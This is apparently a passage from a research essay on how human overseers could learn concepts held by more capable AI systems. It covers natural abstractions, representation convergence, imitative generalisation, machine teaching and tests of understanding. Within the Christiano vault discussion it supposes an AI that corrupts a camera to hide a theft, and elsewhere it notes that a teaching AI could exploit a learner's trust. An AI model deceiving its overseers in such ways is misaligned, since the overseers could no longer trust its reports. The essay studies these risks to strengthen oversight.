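The "only if" half has a short proof. Bob can use the first part of the data itself as his latent, since it mediates trivially. For Alice's guarantee to hold in that case, her latent must be recoverable from the first part alone. By the same argument, it must also be recoverable from the second part alone, and these two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

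In the vault example, the owners' AI tracks what occupies each point in space. If the diamond's location is a natural latent, the AI's variables must determine it, however strange they are, which should help anyone trying to get honest answers from the AI. But this guarantee holds only on average. In the coin example, the average uncertainty of 0.058 bits comes almost entirely from coins within about 0.03 of fair, for which the uncertainty is close to a full bit. Similarly, if someone tampers with the vault's camera, the video no longer reveals where the diamond is, so redundancy fails in that case, but the average hardly changes if tampering is rare.

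Teaching requires translation in the other direction, from the AI's concept to the overseer's. The theorem guarantees this only if the overseer already predicts the relevant parts of the world as well as the AI does. It did not apply to the physician who had never heard of collateral sensitivity, because her predictions differed from the AI's. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the cases where people need teaching, which are those where they predict worse than the AI.

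Natural latents also don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only when some quantity has the same value in both parts of a system and nothing else connects the parts. A gas in equilibrium nearly meets this condition, because each sizeable chunk has the same temperature and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated. A hospital may be far from meeting it, because patients, staff and bacteria all affect one another.

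The argument that different minds will converge on natural latents is presented as informal. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system short of memory or bandwidth should tend to store it. The argument gives less reason to expect convergence from a system with plenty of both.

### Do different models converge?

If the hypothesis is right, separately trained neural networks should come to represent things in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. The researchers found that as vision models and language models grow, the models measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, and proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

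Much of the evidence came from a test on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten pictures that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to that picture's caption. They counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models had more matches with vision models.

Three papers from 2026 have since narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when two models have nothing in common. Larger networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises the scores expected by chance, and they have more layers, which makes it more likely that some will match by chance. The researchers shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions to estimate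 the chance score, then counted only the excess. With one standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the neighbour test it stayed near 0.85, so models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models share even their nearest neighbours. In a pool of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest one may not be very similar, so two models can agree for lack of alternatives. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million, the average overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. For a photograph of a car, a vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model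 finds a caption about the same make. The larger pool made the test stricter, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 with it. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable across pool sizes when the team counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. The vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

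Better models and fuller descriptions did not close the gap either. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models no longer followed the earlier trend towards closer agreement with vision, though the trend partly continued on tests of ordinary language. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words.

The newest of the three papers, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), restores part of the original claim. The team linked all the items in each model into a single network, using the shortest set of links that would join them, and checked which links two models shared. The overlap remained after the correction for chance and generally grew with the models' capacity, so convergence is not confined to close neighbours. But the trend weakened as the team required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

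Fine distinctions could matter most to an overseer. She and the AI may both have the category "resistant infection" but divide it up differently. The schedule's safety depended on a division inside that category, between *Pseudomonas* and *Acinetobacter*. Encouragingly, models trained on the same kind of data agree closely. When Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered items within a category, the correlations were 0.94–0.98. But an AI may learn from genome sequences or sensor logs that people cannot take in, and in that case the comparison between vision and language is probably the better guide.

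Networks with similar internal structure may not represent the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. If part of a network becomes active for every husky in a set of photographs, and every husky is standing on snow, the activity could stand for huskies, for snow or for either. A second network might show the same pattern for a different reason. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what networks supposedly share.

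### Models and people

None of these comparisons includes a person, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people by treating brain activity as another view of the same reality. If brains share the ideal representation, models should match brain recordings better when they are larger, have broader training or handle several kinds of data. Testing this is a reasonable way to find out whether machines have human concepts. But it reveals little about whether people could acquire a machine's concepts, because people in a scanner are using concepts they already have.

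Wentworth and Lorell point to everyday evidence instead. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already picked out most of the things a word might mean. Neural networks also contain many structures that people can recognise, but most of those networks learned from text and pictures that people made. A network that predicts English captions has to learn the concepts English speakers use, whether or not those concepts are natural.

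Programs that learned without human examples are a fairer test of the hypothesis, and their results are mixed. AlphaGo Zero discovered human corner patterns by itself, as the hypothesis predicts, but later stopped using some of them.

### Letting AI speed up science

In the report that introduced the vault, Christiano and colleagues argue against relying on shared concepts. They use a game in which a "builder" proposes a method for training an honest AI and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail but not how likely that is.

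In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. Having people invent break-ins and label the videos would not help, because they would draw only on ideas people already have. The builder therefore proposes that AI assistants suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until people understand the vault as well as its AI does. To give the idea its best chance, Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are safe and honest.

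The breaker replies that *gradient descent* may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors. People learn through arguments and experiments that they can follow, and the two processes may need different amounts of effort to reach the same knowledge. The report's example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might well take much less effort than training a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

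This counterexample depends on a limit on computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI with no safeguards. Under that limit, the assistants could run out of computation before people had learned about the transistors. The counterexample is weaker if more time and money are available.

### Searching for the best lesson

If gradient descent learns so cheaply, the builder suggests, people could use it to find out what they should believe. The method is *imitative generalisation*, and Paul Christiano first described it under the username paulfchristiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*. A computer searches for the text $z$ that would most help people if they took it as true:

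$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z) \Big]$$

$P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the text $z$ before they see any data. $D$ is a set of cases $x$ with known answers $y$, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that someone who has read the text and believes it would give to the right answer. A good text is therefore believable and helps people predict the right answers. Each person judges one case at a time, and a model trained on those judgments predicts the rest, so nobody has to study all the data.

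Suppose, for example, that the helpers know what dogs are but can't tell breeds apart, and that every husky in 200 labelled photographs happens to stand on snow. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another says that a photograph with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. With either text, people choose the right label with a probability of, say, 0.9 per photograph, so both texts score $200 \times \ln 0.9 \approx -21.1$ on the data. A network trained directly on the photographs might adopt either rule, but people find the wolf description much more plausible. If they give that description a prior probability of one in 100 and the snow rule one in 100,000, adding the logs of these priors brings the totals to about −25.7 and −32.6, so the wolf description scores higher.

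The helpers then use the winning text to label a random sample of new photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. A network learns to imitate their answers and labels the remaining photographs. Because people have already labeled huskies without snow, the network doesn't have to generalize to them from photographs with snow.

The formula also allows a surprising idea to win if it predicts well enough, because plausibility counts only once while every photograph adds to the prediction score. If the snow rule had brought people to 0.94 per photograph, it would have gained about 8.7 points and won. An AI could therefore put forward a true concept that people find absurd at first, but a false rule that happened to fit the examples well would also be accepted.

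*Learning the prior* acknowledges that finding the best text may be much harder than training a network directly. It also acknowledges that a few pages of notes can't match years of practice, so the readers would do worse than someone who had worked through the data themselves. The text could grow into a library, with AI systems debating each case and quoting only the relevant passages. But someone would still have to judge whether the library as a whole was plausible, and passages that look sensible one at a time can contradict each other. In a later comment, Christiano wrote that a text good enough to compete would probably have to look much like the weights of a neural network.

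People might instead get the network itself, with each part labeled with its function. The labels could be wrong. Someone might have labeled a snow detector as a husky detector, and it would pass every test on the original photographs. A careful reader could still notice that the "husky" part gets no input from the parts for ears, tails and fur, and become suspicious.

### When "diamond" disappears

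Christiano and colleagues grant that all of these problems might be solved, but they still find a counterexample. In the dog example, every photograph is labeled with the breed, which is what people want to know, but the vault's data are video with no labels for where the diamond really is. The search would reward whatever beliefs best predict the next frames. In the worst case, those beliefs don't include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", so someone who adopted them could predict the video perfectly without knowing whether the diamond was safe.

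The report considers several ways an AI's concepts could differ from people's. The AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, but the three authors doubt that the mismatch would be so tidy. It might use higher-level concepts, such as laws of social change that don't refer to what individual people believe or want. The authors worry most about a mismatch so messy that people wouldn't recognise the AI's basic units as abstractions. They saw early signs of this in the language models of 2021, whose workings were only partly familiar.

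The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that this worst case is unlikely. A diamond is a solid object whose location affects many things far from it, so a good predictor should keep track of it in some form. But a counterexample in this game doesn't have to be likely, and "diamond" is an easy case. The objection is stronger for concepts such as consent or acceptable risk, which an overseer also needs in order to judge a plan.

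Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might still understand an AI's model once they have it in front of them, even if ordinary science could never have found it. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the code, with a computer to run it and a program that turns the results into video. Working out the simulation's rules from inside might have taken tens of thousands of years. They suggest that with the code, people could watch it run, and the right match between its variables and everyday objects might "click into place" in "a mere few years".

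This is an intuition, and they present it as one. They also weren't satisfied with their own reply, because they could not say how people would know that a match was correct, when a false one might feel just as convincing. The intuition has some support from the eye doctors who learned what a retina-reading network relied on, though those features were easy to see.

### Shared concepts and cheap lessons

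A concept can be within everyone's reach in the theorem's sense and still be very hard to learn. Entropy measures the uncertainty that would remain if someone had unlimited time to think. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by this measure a beginner who knows the rules has no uncertainty about the best move. Everything AlphaZero discovered about chess follows from those rules, but the grandmasters, who had known them since childhood, still missed most of its moves.

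Translation can be slow for the same reason. If an AI models a room as particles and fields, someone who wants to know how many people are in it has to translate fields into atoms, then into molecules, solid objects and people. Christiano and colleagues point out that each extra layer could make the translation more complex, with no obvious limit. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that two agents with equivalent latents still face the "hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents.

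Without help, hardly anyone in the network puzzles found the strategy of accepting early losses, but many players learned it from demonstrations. So evidence that people and machines don't share a concept is a weak reason to think people can't learn it.

Imitative generalisation comes closer to measuring what a lesson demands, because it scores a text by what people can do after reading it. But the formula has no penalty for the time readers need, so a text they could absorb in an afternoon would score the same as one that took them ten years, if the two were equally plausible and led to equally good predictions.

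Equivalent concepts can also differ greatly in how easily people learn to use them. Roman and Arabic numerals stand for the same whole numbers, and converting between them loses nothing. Under the theorem, they count as the same latent. But children learn to multiply 38 by 47 on paper with Arabic numerals, and would find XXXVIII times XLVII much harder. If an AI's concept seems impossible to teach, the problem may be the form in which the AI stores it.

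## How does a teacher choose what to show?

A teacher with an hour to explain collateral sensitivity to a physician cannot cover every drug, species and mutation, so the teacher has to pick a few cases that will let the physician handle the rest. *Machine teaching* is the mathematical study of which examples teach a given concept to a given learner with the least effort. Despite the name, either the teacher or the learner may be a person.

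### Two examples instead of hundreds

Suppose a laboratory lines up 1,000 bacterial samples from least to most resistant. A standard dose of a drug kills every sample up to a certain point in the line and none after it. A learner wants to find that exact point, and each example shows whether the dose kills one particular sample.

If the examples come at random, the learner can be certain only after seeing both samples next to the cut-off, the last one that dies and the first one that survives. Without repeats, that takes about 670 examples on average. A learner who chooses which samples to ask about can halve the remaining range with each question and finish in ten questions. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples: sample 412, which dies, and sample 413, which survives. With a million samples, that learner would need about 20 questions, while the teacher would still need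 two examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces the field with a continuous version of this problem.

In 1995, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns defined the *teaching dimension*, which measures how many examples a helpful teacher needs. For a class $C$ of possible concepts,

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min\{\,|S| : c \text{ is the only concept in } C \text{ that fits } S\,\}$$

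Here $S$ is a set of correctly labelled examples and $|S|$ is its size. For each concept, you find the smallest set that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the concept that needs the most examples. For cut-offs on a line, it is two.

Some facts take many more examples to teach than others. Suppose the overseer knows that a treatment schedule is dangerous on at most one of 200 wards. If ward 17 is the dangerous one, the teacher can show her that with a single example. But if no ward is dangerous, the teacher has to show her all 200, because any ward left out could be the exception. She could learn this from far fewer examples if she had a concept that linked the wards, such as which species of bacteria grow on each.

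A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can learn from fewer examples. If both understand that the teacher always shows the first surviving sample, one example is enough to locate the cut-off. Because the example alone does not support that conclusion, the learner is also relying on her trust in the teacher. A teacher with other aims could exploit that trust, in ways that can be described with the same mathematics.

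### The cost of a lesson

The teaching dimension counts only examples and requires the learner to end up exactly right. Zhu, Singla and colleagues state a more general problem:

$$\min_{D}\; \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D)$$

$D$ is the lesson, and $\hat\theta$ is what the learner believes after it. The risk measures how far this belief falls short of the teacher's goal, for example by the learner's error rate on new cases. The cost may be the number of examples or the effort of learning from them, and $\eta$ sets how much error the teacher will accept to reduce the cost by one unit. Unlike the formula for imitative generalisation, this one accounts for the learner's time.

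A teacher with a deadline can fix the amount of teaching and minimise the learners' error, while one who has to bring learners up to a standard can fix the acceptable error and minimise the teaching needed to reach it. The second approach suits overseers better, because a fixed amount of teaching might end while they still make dangerous mistakes.

Finding the best lesson exactly is often infeasible, because the number of possible lessons grows very quickly with the number of examples to choose from. Programs usually use a good approximation, such as repeatedly adding the most useful remaining example. The harder part is the function $\text{Learn}$, the teacher's model of how the learner learns.

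### Misjudging the learner

A small calculation shows how much depends on this model. Suppose the teacher wants to convey that each unit of a drug adds one unit of some effect. A learner who takes data at face value learns this from a single example, in which one unit produced an effect of one. A cautious learner pulls every estimate towards zero, and estimates the effect per unit from one example with dose $x$ and effect $y$ as $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the degree of caution. With $\lambda = 1$, this learner estimates one half from the same example.

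The teacher could compensate for the learner's caution, $\lambda$, by exaggerating. If the teacher reports an effect of two, a learner with $\lambda = 1$ arrives at the correct answer of one. But a learner with $\lambda = 2$ would estimate two thirds, and a learner with no caution would estimate two. A more extreme true example works better. If a dose of ten produced an effect of ten, the learner would estimate 0.99 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.98 with $\lambda = 2$, so the teacher hardly needs to know how cautious the learner is.

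The teacher can also find out how cautious a learner is by asking for a prediction. After the first honest example, a learner who predicts an effect of one half for one unit has a caution of 1, and a learner who predicts one third has a caution of 2. Zhu and colleagues suggest alternating between teaching and this kind of probing, as a schoolteacher does with quizzes.

The chess trial also relied on a model of the learner, though an implicit one, since an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero served as the student. A grandmaster may find quite different concepts easy than the snapshot did, which could be one reason why some of the concepts taught brought no improvement.

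People are harder to model than any of these learners. They forget, so a teacher has to decide when to repeat an example as well as which one to show. Flashcard programs estimate how quickly a student forgets each word and schedule reviews accordingly. The order of examples also affects people, and their attention runs out. They also start with beliefs about what a sensible category looks like, which a teacher can't observe directly.

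### Experiments with human learners

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online workers to recognise butterfly species, retinal conditions and handwritten Chinese characters. Each person saw 20 images with feedback, then took a test on 20 new ones. Some saw random images, and others saw images an algorithm had chosen using a model of the learner. In this model, people hold one rule at a time, keep it while it works, and after a mistake switch to another that fits the evidence better. Some lessons also highlighted the parts of each image that a neural network had relied on. About 40 people took each version.

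| Lesson | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| Random images, highlighted | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Chosen images | 65% | 65% | 52% |
| Chosen images, highlighted | 68% | 72% | 46% |

With groups this small, the differences for butterflies mean little. For retinal scans, the choice of images and the highlights each helped a good deal, and together they helped most. For Chinese characters, the combination did no better than random images without highlights. The algorithm measured how alike the characters were using a neural network, and it showed everyone the same sequence. The third and fourth images showed the same character but looked so different that the vast majority of people got the fourth wrong.

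Mac Aodha and colleagues then rebuilt the lesson using people's judgments of which characters looked alike, and rated the highlights by hand. Scores rose to 65%. The hand-rated highlights may have made most of the difference, because the similarity judgments raised scores by only about one point when the chosen images were shown without highlights.

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) trained a network with more human-like vision, one that withstands the tiny image changes that fool ordinary networks. Its score for the correct category predicted which images people would get wrong. They used the network to pick easy images for beginners and to alter them so that telling features, such as the spots on a moth's wings, stood out. They phased out both kinds of help during training, then tested people on new, unaltered images.

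People identified four moth species with 60% accuracy, compared with 47% after ordinary training, and four kinds of skin lesion with 47% accuracy, compared with 38%. Guessing would give 25% in both cases. Training time also fell by about three minutes, from roughly 14. These are large gains for so little effort, although people still misclassified more than half of the skin lesions. They were tested straight after training, so the test did not measure what they would remember a month later.

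Surprisingly, the easy images helped at least as much when the team shuffled them as when it ordered them from easy to hard. The altered images, however, worked better when the alterations faded gradually. But strong alterations made harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs. This made the contrast with melanoma clear but hid how much harmless moles vary. An overseer who learned from such cases could be badly prepared for less clear-cut ones.

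How well a teacher chooses examples may depend on whether it sees the world as the learner does. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 480 people, who sorted items on a grid after seeing one labelled example per category. A machine teacher chose the examples using its own grid, where the same items could be in different places. Error-free teachers whose grids matched the learner's poorly (0.3 on the team's scale) did about as well as teachers whose grids matched well (0.8) but who mislabelled 40% of items. The team added the labelling errors afterwards, in the analysis, so this result is partly a calculation. Still, it suggests that an AI with superhuman knowledge could be a worse teacher than a person who makes mistakes but sees the world more as the learner does.

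Participants' prior beliefs also influenced their answers here. When the categories ran in columns, many participants ignored the nearest example and filled the grid with tile-like patterns of their own. In simulations where one teacher chose the same examples for a whole class, average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew, then levelled off. Review panel members with different backgrounds might therefore need different lessons.

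A single example can also teach more when its label carries more information than usual. In *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?*, Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues showed 70 people two stick-figure dinosaurs and asked them to sort others into three species. The labels gave each dinosaur's ancestry in percentages. One might be 75% species 3 and 25% species 2, and the other 75% species 1 and 25% species 2. From these labels, a learner could guess that species 2 looks like something between species 1 and species 3, without seeing a pure example of it.

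When participants repeated the task with a new set of dinosaurs, their answers agreed with their earlier ones 74% of the time. People who had seen the same percentages agreed with one another 68% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This is evidence that people drew similar conclusions from the labels, but the experiment had no correct answers, so it could not test whether those conclusions were right.

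### Teaching by conversation

In most of these experiments, the teacher chose the lesson in advance. A language model can change the lesson as it goes, and can explain in words as well as show examples. Kim and colleagues rely on both abilities in their proposal for *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model takes the initiative in teaching its user. In machine teaching terms, the system would build its model of the learner during the lesson.

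The paper's main example is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and introduce a concept under a made-up name, "super_chess_37". It would then set puzzles near the limit of the player's ability and use quizzes to find gaps in the player's understanding. To test whether the player had learned the concept, researchers would show the player new positions and compare the player's judgment of whether the concept applies with AlphaZero's. The paper reports no trial with people.

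Such a teacher may not know what it is trying to teach, although the mathematics assumes that it does. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to explain the grammar. They hope that a model and a user could work out the concept together, with the user posing test cases. They also suggest that researchers alter a model's internal workings while it explains itself, so that a false explanation might conflict with what the researchers observe.

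*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises two objections. First, each conversation goes differently, so researchers cannot easily repeat one or isolate what made it work. Second, a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and propose using language models as stand-ins for human learners in early tests. These would cost less than tests with people, but a stand-in is also a model of the learner and could be wrong in the same ways as other such models.

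The best measurements of conversational teaching come from schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial in UK classrooms, where pupils who got help from LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, did better on the next unit than pupils who got fixed written hints. The estimated probability that this difference was real was above 99.9%, and the probability that LearnLM also did better than human tutors alone was 93.6%. The trial supports the idea that interaction helps, but the pupils were learning material with known answers that their teachers already understood. Explanations from language models have done less well in at least one trial on a harder task.

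### New words for machine concepts

The made-up name in the chess example reflects a separate proposal, from *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), that people should coin words for concepts that machines have and people lack. If researchers find something in a network that responds to cheerful text and call it "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea, whereas a new word reminds them that it may not. A new word also lets people combine the concept with others, as English speakers do with "house" in "courthouse" and "houseboat".

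The three authors grant that any concept may have a long description in ordinary words, but they think it would be too cumbersome for people to use in conversation. They also grant that naming a concept is different from understanding it.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, then used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones to train a word for "good" by Gemma's standards. When they asked for extremely "good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good" ones. For a tiramisu recipe, the first request produced effusive language and the second produced a refusal. A person could learn something from that contrast about what Gemma scores highly, though the gap in scores is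 modest.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model can explain such a word. The team trained words for seven simple behaviours, such as giving short, flattering or wrong answers. On average, a new word moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the target. The team then questioned the model about each word, had a stronger model condense its replies into a description, and used the description in place of the word. The descriptions moved the model 83% of the way on average, while the first synonym it offered moved it only 25%. But for a word that made the model use "like" very often, the description reached just 32%, so the model could follow that word far better than it could explain it.

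Some explanations that worked would puzzle a human reader. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers requested "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and replies from Gemini, another Google model, also became shorter. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A description can pass the test because it steers a machine, yet teach a person nothing. People had also chosen the seven behaviours and already understood them, and neither study of coined words tested whether anyone could learn an unfamiliar concept from them.

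## How can one test that a concept is real and understood?

After teaching an overseer an unfamiliar concept, one must test whether the concept is true of the world and whether she can use it. The main test for both is prediction on held-out cases, but the predictions must be scored against a different answer key for each question.

Suppose a machine proposes a rule for when a drug will kill bacteria, and a physician learns it. A tester takes 60 new bacterial samples, and a laboratory records whether the drug kills each one. The tester checks whether the rule is real by comparing its predictions with the laboratory's results, and whether the physician understood it by comparing her unaided answers with the rule's predictions. If the rule is right about 40 samples and her answers match it on 58, she has learned a poor rule well. If the rule is right about 58 and her answers match it on 40,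 the rule is good but the lesson failed. A tester who counted only her correct answers would find between 38 and 42 in either case, and couldn't tell whether to fix the rule or the lesson.

The grandmasters' puzzles measured agreement with the machine, and the test that Kim and colleagues propose for their talking AlphaZero would do the same. Where nobody can query a machine's concept directly, Kim and colleagues would measure results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. Zhu and colleagues, following the philosopher Sullivan, distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI produces its outputs. Someone overseeing a treatment plan needs the first kind of understanding, in this case of the bacteria.

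Testing whether a concept is real therefore requires answers from outside the machine. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that only experiment, observation or formal proof can settle a machine's claim, and that a review by another language model is not enough. Old results are weak evidence because they may have been in the machine's training data. The best evidence comes from open questions, where the testers record what information the system had and what it predicted before anyone learns the answer.

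### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed grading learning machines partly by what people could learn from them. A *weak* learner gets better at predicting as it sees more data. A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner communicates what it has learned so well that people perform better than if they had studied the data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) classes most modern machine learning, including AlphaGo, as weak by these criteria.

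Researchers measure the ultra-strong criterion with a simple difference:

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_{h}$$

Here $\tau_{ex}$ is the mean score on new cases of people who studied the machine's explanation, and $\tau_h$ is the mean score of a similar group who studied the same examples without the explanation. Neither group can look back at the material during the test. A positive difference means the explanation helped, and a negative one means it did harm. The grandmasters' trial had no comparison group of this kind. King credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration, in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but could apply a machine-learned definition of it to new cases.

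Explanations can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used a game in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but is presented so differently that few players would recognise it. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. They compared 29 people who saw these explanations with 29 who saw only the correct moves, all of them middling players at the start. The explanations helped when a win was two moves away (p = 0.028). When it was three moves away, people who saw the explanations did worse after the lesson (p = 0.005).

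According to the team, an explanation must be short enough to learn and easier to apply than solving the problem from scratch. They call this range the *cognitive window*. The rule for winning in three moves had seven parts. Judging by the players' written descriptions, the online participants seemed able to manage about two parts and a group of students about four. Someone who remembers half of such a rule may play worse than someone who never saw it. The evidence for harm is limited because it comes from one kind of position in one game, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. But it justifies checking that a lesson hasn't made an overseer's judgement worse.

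Splitting a long rule into steps may help people understand it. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), the order in which people learned two tasks sometimes affected how well they understood them, and explanations of the first task could improve their understanding of the second. Some participants rediscovered a divide-and-conquer strategy for sorting.

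### The circuit trial

In all these studies, experts wrote the templates that turned a program's rules into sentences. If language models could do this work, machines could teach far more concepts. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do it.

The concept was a strategy for finding faults. An electrical circuit contains one broken component, and a light bulb is off. The tester can connect extra power at some point in the circuit. If the bulb comes on, the fault lies before that point, and otherwise it lies elsewhere. The best first test divides the components that could be broken as evenly as possible. With eight such components, a four-four split yields one bit of information, while a one-seven split yields only 0.54 bits. Participants earned points for each choice in proportion to the information it would yield, and the best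 available test earned one point.

A program learned the strategy from example circuits. Two language models translated its code into plain English, and a third condensed their accounts into an explanation. Three models then graded all the candidate explanations, though two of these models had written some of the candidates. The researchers chose from the top quarter after checking for errors.

The team recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 studied examples with feedback, 62 also received the AI-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations by an expert instead. To make sure people worked unaided, the team hid instructions in the page that would show up only if someone pasted the page into a chatbot. Everyone then answered 15 questions: five on circuits, five on finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five on finding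 a number in an ordered list. The last two sets tested whether people could apply the strategy to problems that looked different.

The explanations had no significant overall effect on any of the three (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). King points out that a negative result is informative only if the experiment could have detected the effect. Groups of 40 and 62 give roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a benefit of just under 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

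The expert's explanations did seem to help one subgroup. Among the 56 people who had scored well on their first question, those who read the explanations did better on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046) and those who read the AI's version (p = 0.038). But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it involved fewer than 20 people per condition on average. For pipes and lists, a benefit appeared only after they divided people again by reading time and, for pipes, set aside the easier questions. A new trial would have to confirm these benefits.

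The AI judges' ratings are the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to automate teaching. The judges preferred the AI-written explanations to the templates from earlier studies, including templates that had succeeded in teaching people. They also gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation whose method fails on circuits with branches. They looked for depth, creativity and detail, among other things, and did not mark explanations down for being too much to take in. The expert explained how to choose a test in three sentences, while the AI's version named four "strategies", such as an "Optimal Test Finder", and listed five steps for applying them.

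DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these explanations. Current models are far ahead of them and may well teach better, but finding out would require another trial with people, because the judges' ratings in this one did not predict what people learned.

### Why overseers can't grade themselves

The overseer's own report that she understood is a poor guide, though it would be much easier to get than a test result. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, an error known as the *illusion of explanatory depth*. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, they asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an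 expert's account. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that ratings fell sharply at each stage, often to the participants' surprise. The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures, and later studies have found it in experts too.

Two of the causes Keil suggests apply directly to lessons. People mistake what they can see in front of them for knowledge in their heads, so a physician with a clear diagram on the screen may feel that she knows what it shows. People who know what a part is for also tend to assume that they know how it works. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding just after an explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in an authoritative source could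 make this worse, which is a concern if the teacher is an AI known to be superhuman.

Ylikoski argues that scientists are likely to have the illusion too, partly because they have no expert answer to check their explanations against and partly because they rely on colleagues whose understanding they can't inspect. A review panel has both problems. Each member may feel that the panel understands the plan because they assume another member does.

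Asking the overseer to explain the concept is a better test than asking how she feels about it, but it isn't precise. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after people tried to explain how a zipper works, they also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest in general, without showing them what they have missed. Explanation can also be too strict a test. In the island game, no online player gave a good description of how to win in three moves, although about half of the moves they were trying to describe had been correct.

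### What sixty correct answers prove

Suppose the physician answers 60 randomly chosen cases without a mistake. If her true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{60}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that her error rate on cases like these is below about 5%. When there are no mistakes, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases. If she makes one mistake in 60, the bound rises to nearly 8%.

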